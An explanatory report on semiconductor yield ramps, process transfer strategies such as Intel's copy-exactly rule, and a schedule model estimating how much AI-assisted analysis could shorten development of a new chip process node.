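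During the ramp, the main cause of yield loss shifts from systematic faults to particles. Systematic faults, such as errors in the process settings and layouts that don't print properly, tend to ruin chips in a regular pattern, and a good fix is permanent. Appleyard and colleagues note that errors in the process settings are a more serious problem in new processes than in mature ones. Particles keep appearing because chamber walls flake, pumps wear and polishing pads shed material. If 60% of chips escape the systematic faults and 80% escape the particles, the yield is 48%. Raising the first figure to 97% brings the yield to 78%, and nearly all the remaining loss then comes from particles. New products can bring systematic faults back, since each has layouts the fab hasn't made before.

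### A week of yield learning

Fabs inspect a sample of wafers after selected steps. An optical scanner compares neighbouring chips, which should look identical, and records where they differ. Engineers examine some of these places with an electron microscope and sort the defects by type. When the wafers are finished, engineers compare the defect map with the map of failed chips to estimate how often each type of defect makes a chip fail.

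Then they rank the losses. In this invented example, each wafer holds 600 chips:

| Defect | Defects per wafer | Share that kill a chip | Chips lost per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flakes from an etching chamber | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Scratches from polishing | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Small particles from deposition | 150 | 4% | 6 |

The deposition particles are by far the most common defect but ruin the fewest chips, so the team starts with the flakes. To find their source, engineers run clean wafers through one machine at a time and count the particles before and after. Semiconductor Digest calls this kind of tool monitoring the established best practice for isolating sources of random defects. It adds that the same types of defects lower yield and make chips fail early in use, so a fix can improve reliability too.

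If the team replaces a worn part in the etching chamber, it can use clean wafers to confirm within hours that there are fewer flakes. Finding out whether more chips work takes longer. If the etch comes 40 days into a 120-day flow, the first finished wafers with the fix arrive 80 days after the repair, though tests partway through the flow can give an earlier indication. At 5,000 wafers a week, about 57,000 unfinished wafers have already passed the etch when the team makes the repair, and all of them carry the old number of flakes.

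Engineers keep making fixes during the 80 days it takes to confirm one. At one fix a week, about 11 are unconfirmed at any time, and it is hard to tell which of them raised the yield. To measure a fix's effect, engineers can apply it to half the chambers first and compare the wafers from each half. If yield varies from wafer to wafer with a standard deviation of five percentage points, they need about 450 wafers from each half to detect a gain of one point with confidence. That is little more than a day's output for this fab and almost two weeks' for the development line. They need more wafers if those from the same lot tend to have similar yields.

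### Copy the line or improve it

By the time a volume fab opens, toolmakers often sell a better machine than the one on the development line, and the fab's engineers see ways to improve the recipes. Intel used to let its engineers try such changes. When it moved its 1-micrometre process into three factories, the second and third made many changes and then needed several months to catch up, because each had to repeat much of the same learning. With the 0.8-micrometre process, reaching equivalent yields took about a year.

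Intel introduced its "copy exactly" rule around 1991, according to *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004). A new fab had to reproduce everything that might affect the process, down to the number of bends in the pipes. Engineers checked the gas flows, temperatures and other inputs first, then the result of each step, then test structures and finally the finished chips. If something didn't match, they had to find the cause rather than compensate with another setting, because that could upset something nobody was measuring.

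Copying the development line made faults easier to find. During one transfer, the metal lines had a subtle defect. Because almost everything else was identical to the development line, engineers had only two possible causes to check, and within a week they traced the defect to a typing error in a recipe.

Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, reviewed Intel's 1-micrometre ramp and concluded that uncontrolled engineering changes can limit output. He reported better results on the 0.5-, 0.35- and 0.25-micrometre processes, which Intel had copied exactly. The evidence comes from Intel and spans different process generations, so some of the improvement may be due to experience or better machines.

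TSMC chose differently. In his oral history for the Computer History Museum, Chiang says copying was great for Intel because it lowered the risk, but when a more efficient machine came out a year later, TSMC would adopt it and Intel would not, so TSMC's costs fell below Intel's. He also says Intel could charge $20,000 for a wafer while TSMC could charge only $4,000. At those prices, a machine that saves $200 per wafer saves TSMC 5% of its revenue per wafer and Intel 1%. A wafer lost to a failed change costs Intel five times as much in sales as it costs TSMC.

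Toolmakers sided with TSMC. Terwiesch and Xu quote a marketing director at one toolmaker who complained that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business". He had an interest in selling newer equipment, but the drawback he describes is real.

### When a freeze pays

Terwiesch and Xu, whose work the Intel Foundation partly funded, built a mathematical model of the choice. It tracks the quality of the recipe and, separately, how well the fab knows how to carry it out. They compare this to learning the piano, where a player can practise an easy piece to perfection and still stumble on moving to a harder one. The fab's knowledge K changes at the rate

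dK/dt = a × (learning effort) − b × (process change)

where a is how quickly effort turns into knowledge and b is how much of that knowledge a change makes obsolete. Yield rises with K, but by less and less as it approaches 100%.

Because of that flattening, the same change does more damage early in the ramp. Take the curve Y = 1 − e^(−K), which has the required shape, and a change that costs 0.3 units of knowledge:

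| | Yield before the change | Yield just after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the ramp (K = 0.7) | 50% | 33% | 17 points |
| Late in the ramp (K = 2.3) | 90% | 86% | 3.5 points |

Postponing an improvement can therefore be worthwhile even if making it costs nothing. In the model, a freeze is best when the fab starts with little knowledge, learning is difficult, demand grows steeply and the product will sell for only a short time.

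Most of those conditions hold at the start of any leading-edge node, but TSMC's nodes today do not have a short selling life. N3 entered volume production in late 2022, and 张 reports that TSMC is still building N3 fabs, one of which should start production in the first half of 2028. Refusing better machines for more than five years would be expensive, so a foundry with long-lived nodes has good reason to copy closely until yields are high and then start making improvements. Intel's own rule also let production engineers lead improvements once a process was stable, so the two companies' policies differ more in when they allow changes than in whether they allow them.

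### What the Berkeley researchers found

In the 1990s, the Competitive Semiconductor Manufacturing programme at the University of California, Berkeley, collected data from fabs around the world that made memory, logic and custom chips. For each new process, researchers recorded the defect density in its first quarter in the manufacturing fab and the average quarterly improvement. Fabs that began with a high defect density found it very hard to catch up, especially in processes with the finest features.

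Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that yields improved faster when a fab assigned more engineers to experiments and problem-solving, so production volume alone did not explain the improvement. New processes did better when the company had a dedicated development fab, when that fab was close to the manufacturing site, and when both had the same equipment. The paper's explanation is that knowledge is lost in a transfer, since some of what engineers learn is specific to the place where they learned it. It also found that a new process slows the improvement of older ones because it takes engineers away from them.

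These are correlations, and a company that buys matching equipment may also be better run in other ways. Large differences between firms remained after Hatch and Mowery controlled for such practices. The practices also explained much less among makers of custom chips, some of which worked as foundries.

Appleyard and colleagues used the same data to estimate the cost of poor early yield for eight processes that made 4-megabit memory chips. They assumed that every wafer cost $1,000 and compared each process with the best yield in the group at the time. Before yield losses, a chip cost about $15 to make. For one early entrant, poor yield added almost $14. Another process had such low yield at the start that the added cost briefly exceeded $1,400 per chip. The gaps narrowed, but some remained after three years.

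Memory prices fell so fast that the revenue lost by starting late exceeded the cost of poor yields, which is an argument for moving a process into production before it is perfect. But the estimate leaves out the harm to older products in the same fab, and a foundry that sells wafers under long contracts doesn't face the same collapse in prices.

The researchers also studied two companies in detail and gave them pseudonyms. Supreme Technologies was introducing a memory process, and Multiplex Electronics was introducing a logic process.

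| | Supreme | Multiplex |
|---|---|---|
| New steps in the process | About 90% | No more than 30%, as a goal |
| Development fab | Small, with at most one of several critical machines | Large enough for early commercial production |
| Receiving fab | Chosen less than six months before the transfer, with a different wafer size | Same equipment as the development fab |
| Outcome or goal | About a year late | Yield within 1% of the development fab's at transfer |

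At the time of transfer, Multiplex's development fab processed up to seven times as many wafers per week as Supreme's, so its engineers encountered volume-production problems before they handed the process over. The development and receiving fabs then partially processed more than 200 test wafers to check that their results matched. The system took about six years to put in place and sometimes delayed the adoption of better machines.

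Supreme's trouble began well before the transfer. Its managers later said they should have tried fewer new steps on a smaller version of an existing chip. The companies also made different products, so the comparison can't show how much of Supreme's delay better copying would have prevented. The dollar amounts and yields in all this work are long out of date, but the mechanisms should still hold because today's processes have far more steps that can interact.

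### What the documents leave out

Both companies sent engineers between their fabs. Multiplex brought production staff to the development site for six months to a year. Appleyard and colleagues explain that a written specification rarely describes failed experiments, whose details are often only in one engineer's notebook or memory. Without that engineer, the receiving fab may repeat them.

TSMC once moved people in the other direction, to its American fab, WaferTech, which in 1999 was performing far below its fabs in Taiwan. Chiang recalls that a vice president called 20 people into his office one by one, from the fab manager to production supervisors, and gave them three weeks to get ready for two years in America. He says they fixed the fab. At Hewlett-Packard, he says, it took about six months to persuade one engineer to take a foreign post. He adds that younger TSMC employees don't have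 the same commitment, so the company may not be able to do this again as it expands abroad.

### Experiments against output

A fab can't sell the wafers its engineers use for experiments. Terwiesch and Bohn's *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* models this tradeoff. Experiments are expensive early in the ramp because prices are high, but an improvement made then benefits more wafers.

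Suppose a fab makes 5,000 wafers a week with 600 chips on each, at a yield of 50%. An experiment on 500 wafers sacrifices 150,000 good chips. If it raises the yield by one point, the fab gains 30,000 chips a week and recovers the loss in five weeks. The experiment is well worth running with a year of production left, but with only a month left it would lose more chips than it gained. Experiments are even more worthwhile during a ramp, because the improvement will apply to a growing number of wafers.

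### N2's first year

N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. It accounted for 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. 张 gives TSMC's total revenue for the third quarter as $46.7 billion, up 16% from the second. If wafer revenue grew at the same rate, N2's revenue roughly tripled between the two quarters (8/3 × 1.16 ≈ 3.1). Because TSMC rounds the shares to whole percentages, the factor could be from 2.5 to 4.

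Better yield can't explain much of that increase. Customers normally pay by the wafer, so N2's revenue depends mainly on how many wafers TSMC delivers. Most of the wafers delivered in the third quarter had entered the fab months earlier. Wei said in October that N2's yield was good but gave no figure.

The ramp also lowers profit margins for a while. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points to 66.4% in the third quarter, mainly because of N2, and the company expected N2 and its overseas fabs to lower it to about 66% in the fourth. A fab must pay for its machines from the start, when it has few wafers to spread the cost over.

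### Yield, machines, buildings and demand

The number of good chips a fab can sell depends on how many wafers it can process, how many chips on them work and how many chips customers want. Suppose a fab has machines for 10,000 wafers a month, each with 600 chips, and customers want 5 million chips a month:

| | Good chips per month | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| Yield of 60% | 3.6 million | 3.6 million |
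| Yield of 80% | 4.8 million | 4.8 million |
| Yield of 60%, 50% more machines | 5.4 million | 5 million |
| Yield of 80%, 50% more machines | 7.2 million | 5 million |

Bohn and Terwiesch show in *The Economics of Yield-Driven Processes* that yield matters most when capacity is short. In the first two rows, better yield means 1.2 million more chips to sell. In the last two, it adds no sales but lets the fab fill the same orders with fewer wafers.

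Leachman's cost model for fabs, as Engineers Edge describes it, counts separate delays for construction, process qualification, installing and qualifying equipment, raising the yield and moving wafers through the fab. TSMC's second fab in Arizona illustrates the delay after construction. The building was finished by October 2026 and TSMC was installing machines, but it expected to start production only in the third quarter of 2027, 9 to 11 months later, even though it has run the fab's N3 process since 2022.

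N3 is the clearest case of a node with a working process but too little capacity. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once the node reaches its capacity target. For N3, it is instead building new fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and converting N5 machines to N3 while they are being built.

N2 appears to be in a similar position, since TSMC plans to more than double the node's capacity in 2027. The company has nearly 20 fabs under construction worldwide, and its finance chief said in October that equipment supply was tight. Demand could still become the limit, since much of it comes from AI data centres that need buildings and electricity. TSMC has sent teams to check on construction and power supplies at American data centres, and Wei said the results were good.

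### AI in the fab's weekly work

Machine learning models can train on data from far more wafers during a ramp than during development. At Intel, AI agents reportedly detect equipment anomalies 30% sooner. If a fault would otherwise go unnoticed for ten hours on a machine that processes 50 wafers an hour, detecting it three hours sooner protects 150 of the 500 wafers.

The agents reportedly saved $7.5 million a year in one case, which is small next to a fab's output. At $20,000 a wafer, that is the price of 375 wafers, or about half a day's production for a fab making 5,000 a week. Some of the savings may also have come from repairs or engineers' time. Intel's figures measure detection and cost, so they don't show whether yield rose faster.

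AI would do more for the ramp if it let engineers remove causes of yield loss faster. Suppose a fab needs 20 fixes to raise its yield from 60% to 80%. At one fix a week, it makes the last one after 20 weeks, and the first wafers with all 20 come out about 11 weeks later, in week 31. At two a week, they come out in week 21. Doubling the rate of fixes therefore makes the yield ramp only about 1.5 times as fast, because wafers still take about 11 weeks to go through the fab. Faster fixes would not help the fab reach its planned number of wafers sooner if the machines needed to make them have not arrived.

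## How much of the schedule AI could remove

AI can shorten a node's schedule only by speeding up work on the critical path. An estimate of the total time saved therefore has to start with what determines the length of each stage.

| Stage | What mostly sets its length | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Materials research | Trial devices, wrong turns, and the wait for the old technology to reach its limits | Fair: well-dated histories, but only of ideas that succeeded |
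| Pathfinding | Analysis and decisions, then trial wafers and customers' targets | Poor: chipmakers publish no breakdown |
| Module development | Short-loop wafers, imaging and analysis | Fair: one detailed study of a simulated etch, and small trials on real machines |
| Integration | Full-flow wafers | Fair: fab cycle times are public, but the number of cycles is one executive's recollection |
| Readiness tests | Full-flow wafers and failure analysis | Fair: TSMC gives dated yields without the test conditions |
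| Reliability qualification | Wafers and stress tests | Good: industry standards fix the main stress time |
| First products | Customers' design and validation work | Fair: public dates for a handful of chips |
| Ramp | Buildings, machines and wafers in progress, with some analysis | Mixed: recent dates from TSMC, but studies of learning from the 1990s |

Analysis and decisions probably take the largest share of the time in pathfinding, which is also the stage with the poorest evidence.

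### A model of the whole node

The model below adds up four parts of the schedule as if each had to wait for the one before. All figures are in days.

| Part of the schedule | Wafers, tests and other work | Analysis and decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinding | 182.5 | 182.5 | 365 |
| Six full-flow cycles | 540 | 126 | 666 |
| Qualification | 122 | 14 | 136 |
| Ramp | 292 | 73 | 365 |
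| Whole node | 1,136.5 | 395.5 | 1,532 |

The most reliable of these inputs is the 42-day stress test in qualification, which comes from JEDEC's standard. The six cycles come from Chiang's account of TSMC around 2000. Each takes the 111 days worked out earlier: 80 for wafer processing, 10 for measurement, and 21 for analysis and decision. Module development and readiness tests have no row because they run alongside those cycles. The year for pathfinding, the half of it that goes to analysis, and the one-fifth share in the ramp are guesses.

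Two of the model's inputs, 80 days in the fab and a one-year ramp, are probably too low for a 2-nanometre node. Rapidus put the industry's typical time in the fab at 120 days, so 80 days assumes that development lots get some priority. Wei gave a range of one to two years for a ramp. The last column of the next table uses 120 days and 18 months instead. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

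| Scenario | First set of inputs | Slower wafers and ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,532 days | 1,995 days |
| No time spent on analysis or decisions | 1,136 (26% less) | 1,563 (22% less) |
| Four cycles instead of six | 956 (38% less) | 1,303 (35% less) |
| A quarter less wafer processing time in the cycles and qualification | 856 (44% less) | 1,153 (42% less) |

With the slower inputs, the node takes five and a half years, which is within TSMC's range of five to seven years. The first set of inputs gives only 4.2 years. The percentages barely differ between the two sets, so the conclusions don't depend much on which is more accurate.

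No real system will make analysis instant. If AI halved the time for analysis and decisions, it would save 198 of the 1,532 days, or 13%. Decisions may be harder to speed up than analysis. Siemens, which sells software to chipmakers, argues on its blog that the limiting factor is increasingly knowing which results to trust and what to do next. If AI did all the analysis in the six cycles instantly but people still took a week over each decision, those cycles would get 84 days shorter in total, compared with 126 if decisions were instant too.

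### The changes that save the most

Making one change at a time to the original 1,532 days shows how much each is worth alone:

| Change | Days saved | Share of the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Two fewer full-flow cycles | 222 | 14% |
| Instant analysis and decisions in pathfinding | 183 | 12% |
| A quarter less wafer processing time in the cycles and qualification | 140 | 9% |
| Instant analysis and decisions in the six cycles | 126 | 8% |
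| Instant analysis and decisions in the ramp | 73 | 5% |
| Instant analysis and decisions in qualification | 14 | 1% |

The number of cycles matters most. Six is a plausible count for a modern node, though it may be low. TSMC started developing A14 in 2023 and plans risk production in 2027. If one of those four years went to pathfinding, the other three have room for about seven successive 151-day cycles, each including 120 days of wafer processing.

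The next guess is that analysis and decisions take up half of pathfinding. If they take up a quarter, removing them from every stage saves 20% of the schedule instead of 26%. If they take up three-quarters, it saves 32%.

To reduce the number of cycles, engineers have to choose better experiments and fixes, which faster analysis doesn't necessarily help them do. Suppose they use the six cycles to solve three problems in a row, and each attempted fix has a 50% chance of working. Each problem then takes two cycles on average. Reducing the total to four cycles would require a 75% chance of success, because 3 / 0.75 = 4. IBM's redesign of its gate cap, which engineers first worked out in software, suggests that such an improvement is possible for some faults. None of the AI systems described in the earlier sections has shown it across a series of full-flow lots.

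How quickly wafers move through a fab depends mostly on how many machines the fab has and how full it keeps them. AI can help with scheduling and maintenance. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites an industry analysis that associates AI with 3 to 5% higher equipment throughput in selected uses. Wang warns against assuming that delivery time improves by the same amount, and the improvement can be much larger or smaller.

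The machine in the earlier queueing example is busy 90% of the time and takes an hour per lot, so a lot spends ten hours there, nine of them waiting. If the machine becomes 5% faster and the number of lots stays the same, the formula gives 6.7 hours, a third less. If it becomes 3% faster, the formula gives 7.7 hours. A small gain in speed could therefore in principle deliver the one-quarter reduction that the model assumes. But a chipmaker short of capacity would probably use the gain to run more wafers, which would bring the queue back. The formula also did poorly on real factory data in INFICON's study.

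### Work that already overlaps

The model treats all the work as sequential, but real development teams do much of it in parallel. In the earlier examples of overlap, AI could cut only four months from a 12-month pathfinding stage and nothing from a full-flow cycle that already took 90 days instead of 111.

With both kinds of overlap, the node takes 1,406 days without AI. Removing the time spent on analysis and decisions saves 122 days in pathfinding, 14 in qualification and 73 in the ramp, a total of 209 days or 15%. That is a little over half the saving in the serial model. TSMC finished N2's standard life test 10 to 12 months before volume production, so qualification may not be on the critical path.

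AI could even lengthen some waits. Wang points out that if a system produces chip designs faster than engineers and tools can check them, the queue for checking grows. In a fab, the scarce resource is experimental wafers. If AI suggests many more experiments and the development line runs them all, every lot waits longer for machines.

Someone also has to maintain the AI systems and check their answers. Wang's model of a complete chip project allows 3% of the original schedule for this kind of overhead. On a node that takes 1,532 days, that is 46 days, so instant analysis would save 23% of the schedule instead of 26%.

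### When the fab or the customer sets the date

A new node also needs an equipped fab. Suppose construction starts on the first day of pathfinding and the fab takes 30 months (912 days), the midpoint of Wei's two to three years. In the model, the process is ready for the ramp on day 1,167, so the fab has 255 days of slack.

If analysis and decisions take no time, the process is ready on day 844 but has to wait for the fab. The ramp starts on day 912 and ends on day 1,204, 21% sooner than today. Removing two cycles and speeding up the wafers makes the process ready on day 564, but it still has to wait for the fab, so the node still finishes on day 1,204. All three scenarios therefore save 21%, compared with 26%, 38% and 44% in the serial model.

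To get the full 44%, the chipmaker would have to start building 348 days before pathfinding began, without knowing which machines the process would need. A company with TSMC's order book can take part of that risk, since it could use the building for an existing node if the new one ran late. The risk would be much larger for Intel or Rapidus, which have fewer committed customers. If the fab took only two years to build, the best possible saving would be 33%.

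Customers' design work sets an even tighter limit. In the earlier example, a customer needed 22 months to get from version 0.9 of the design kit to a qualified product, even without a redesign. For the product to be ready on day 1,167, the kit has to arrive by about day 500, barely one full-flow cycle after pathfinding. Foundries can't check their transistor models against silicon that early. So either a real node must take longer than the modeled schedule or its first customers must do much of their work with an earlier kit, and probably both are true.

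Developing the process faster makes this mismatch worse. If the process is ready on day 564, a customer who needs 22 months for design and validation would have had to receive the kit before pathfinding began. Chip design would have to speed up too. If design and validation took half as long, 11 months, the customer would need the kit around day 230, during the first full-flow cycle.

### Failures and restarts

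A failed qualification that needs new wafers adds 136 days to the modelled schedule, or 122 if analysis is instant. Larger failures can add more time than all the savings in the model combined. Intel's 10-nanometre process reached volume production about three years late, while the model's most optimistic scenario saves less than two years. In Wang's formula, the expected delivery time is the time a project takes if nothing goes wrong, plus the delay from each possible setback multiplied by its probability. A 20% chance of a three-year delay therefore adds 219 days on average, and halving that chance would save about 110 days, as much as avoiding one full-flow cycle.

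AI might help here by exposing an overambitious target before the chipmaker freezes the node's definition. It could also make matters worse if managers trust the simulations enough to set more aggressive dimensions and leave less time for trial wafers. Engineers would then find the errors during integration, when they take much longer to fix.

### The years before pathfinding

The schedule counted here starts after materials research, where some of the largest speed-ups have appeared. The Asia Business Daily's *Sk Hynix Vice President Lee Seonghun* reports that the Korean memory maker SK hynix has cut the time it takes to identify suitable materials by a factor of about 400.

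None of that would shorten the 1,532 days. It would help a future node by making a better material available when pathfinding begins, but only if the search had been the slow part. The five successful innovations in the historical cases took about ten years on average from first demonstration to product. Instant analysis would save 396 days, or 11% of that time, and the best scenario would save 676 days, or 19%.

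### "No shortcuts"

Wei's comment to investors that there are no shortcuts was more about rivals and newcomers than about AI. On TSMC's July call, an analyst asked whether Samsung's profits and the US government's support for Intel could threaten TSMC. Wei answered that money and government help are welcome, but that technology, manufacturing and customer trust matter most.

On this reading, he is claiming that nobody can skip a step, and the model supports that. Even if analysis and decisions took no time, a node in the model would need three years for wafer processing, testing and machine installation. TSMC also did not announce an earlier production date for A14, even though A14's memory yield was ahead of N2's.

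A stronger claim, that nobody can make the steps themselves much faster, would be true only if the number of full-flow cycles stayed about the same however good the predictions became, and if fabs remained unable or unwilling to give development wafers more priority. TSMC's history is some evidence against the second condition, since Chiang credits the company's rise partly to moving research wafers through three shifts a day.

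### A third of today's timeline

Chen (2026), a senior architect at the AI chip design company Tenstorrent, makes the boldest forecast. In *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Chen calls a fall to one-third of today's timeline "a credible outcome", even if research spending stays flat. Chen says that design problems that used to take weeks to fix, and sometimes a full quarter, can now often take days. Chen expects the turnaround for test chips to move from months towards days and many advanced chip projects to take six to nine months.

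The article gives no data, and it is about designing chips on an existing process. For a new node, a third of the model's schedule is 511 days, but with 80-day lots, the wafers and measurements for six cycles alone take 540 days.

Cutting the schedule to a third would be less far-fetched with the hot lots Rapidus has promised. If each development cycle took 15 days in the fab and 10 days of measurement, six cycles would take 150 days. Qualification would take another 57, leaving 304 days for pathfinding and the ramp, which need about 475 in the model even with instant analysis. Reaching a third would therefore require hot lots that work as promised in every development cycle, no time spent on analysis or decisions anywhere, and a further 36% cut in the physical work of pathfinding and the ramp. The fab would also have to be under construction more than a year before pathfinding started.

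Chen expects production limits to appear sooner as design gets faster, and lists reliable manufacturing capacity among the factors that will determine which companies succeed. Chen and Wei largely agree on this point.

Wang's scenarios for chip design are more modest. Wang assumes that a project ending with a qualified chip spends 15% of its time on specification and logic design, 35% on verification, 20% on integration and physical checks, 20% on fabrication and assembly, and 10% on testing the finished silicon. In the middle scenario, design becomes four times as fast and verification twice as fast, but fabrication becomes only 3% faster. The whole project then takes 32% less time, compared with 14% less in the cautious scenario and 50% less in the most optimistic one.

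These figures cover about the same range as the results from the model of a node. Both sets of results depend on assumed inputs, so their similarity isn't evidence that either is right. Wang describes the inputs as hypothetical and the results as research targets.

### What toolmakers promise

Lam Research makes the most specific claim about speed. Evertiq's *Lam Research to invest more than $3 billion in global R&D lab* (2026) reports that the company shortened process development cycles by up to 2.5 times in recent work with customers. Lam credits a network of laboratories in the United States, Asia and Europe that runs around the clock and supports more than a million experiments a year. Chiang similarly attributes TSMC's speed 25 years ago to round-the-clock work, though TSMC relied on night shifts rather than laboratories in different time zones.

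Lam's factor of 2.5 would cut a 111-day full-flow cycle to 44 days, but the wafers alone spend 80 days in the fab. The figure therefore almost certainly refers to developing single steps or small groups of steps. A 15-day short loop could fall to six days if engineers in another time zone took over the analysis each evening. That would make the node ready sooner only if a module was holding up the next full-flow lot.

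Over the next five years, Lam plans to spend more than $3 billion and raise its capacity for experiments by over 50%. It aims to compress development "from pathfinding to fab deployment", according to the text of the announcement in Pipeline. When each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, the extra capacity would speed up the series only if experiments had been waiting for a free machine.

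Applied Materials promises to cut the path from concept to commercialisation from 10–12 years to as little as six, but that period includes research that the model leaves out. The company attributes the expected saving to co-location and early access to tools, not AI. Gary Dickerson, its chief executive, told Fortune that until companies work together in the laboratory, "they don't know what they don't know", and Oreskovic adds that knowing earlier what is feasible should mean fewer dead ends. If so, EPIC's benefit would come from avoided cycles, the most valuable kind of saving in the model. The promise can be met only if handovers and dead ends account for four to six years of the present path.

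### Running faster to keep the same pace

SK hynix makes a more modest claim. At an industry conference in February 2026, Lee Sunghoon, who heads process research there, said that AI models let engineers evaluate more materials and find good process conditions with fewer experiments. But he expected an AI system shared with partners to let the company "maintain the current development cadence", meaning the interval between finishing one technology and the next (SK hynix, 2026). He expects the technical difficulty to rise sharply after 2027.

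Suppose, in the model, that the next node has more layers, so its wafers take 100 days instead of 80, and that it needs eight cycles instead of six. Developing it would take 1,934 days without AI, and 1,497 if AI cut the time for analysis and decisions to zero. AI would have removed 437 days of work, but an outsider comparing the dates of the two nodes would see that the new one took only 35 days less than today's.

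But cadence differs from project length, because a company can keep finishing a node every two years while each takes longer, as long as it works on more of them at once. SK hynix already uses another method, designing a common platform for several generations instead of developing each from scratch. Lee also saw an obstacle to shared AI models, which would need process data that companies guard.

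Samsung's reported gains are in single tasks. TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking* cites a Korean newspaper's report that, with AI, Samsung's memory division needs over 95% less time to readjust a design kit after a process change. If a readjustment would otherwise take six weeks and designers have to wait for it, that saves about 40 days each time. It saves little if they can keep working with the old kit. According to the same report, after Samsung introduced Anthropic's Claude Code, it verified one customer's chip in two days instead of more than a month.

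According to TrendForce, Samsung requires equipment suppliers to build AI agents into new machines, and SK hynix is trying out agents on its packaging and test lines and wants autonomous factories by 2030. These plans concern the ramp and later production, where the model includes only 73 days of analysis and decisions that AI could remove.

### The search for a node that AI shortened

The closest public case is Micron's 1γ (1-gamma) process for making DRAM, the main working memory in computers. In Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said that 1γ had reached mature yields in record time, "50% faster than in the prior generation". He also said that Micron had improved yield by analysing five times as many wafer images in a year and doubling the useful data it collected from its machines.

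He didn't say that AI caused the faster ramp. The two statements come in different parts of his remarks, and there were other reasons for the ramp to improve. 1γ is the first DRAM generation that Micron has produced with EUV lithography, according to TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM*. Micron's product page says that improvements in its EUV process let it make finer features in less time. Fewer patterning steps also mean fewer places for a defect to arise.

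The size of the gain is also unclear. "50% faster" could mean one and a half times the speed, which would shorten a 365-day ramp by 122 days, or half the time, which would shorten it by 183. Both are well above the 73 days allotted to analysis and decisions in the model. If AI was responsible for most of the gain, either the model's one-fifth share for that work is too low or AI helped engineers reach the right fixes in fewer attempts. If EUV was responsible, the case provides little evidence about AI's effect.

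At most, Micron shortened the time it took to reach mature yield, and it doesn't say in its remarks how long 1γ took to develop. None of the other companies here credits AI with an earlier production date for a whole node. Micron could make its case much stronger by publishing how many wafer lots 1γ and its predecessor each needed to reach the same yield, and which fixes engineers found with AI's help.
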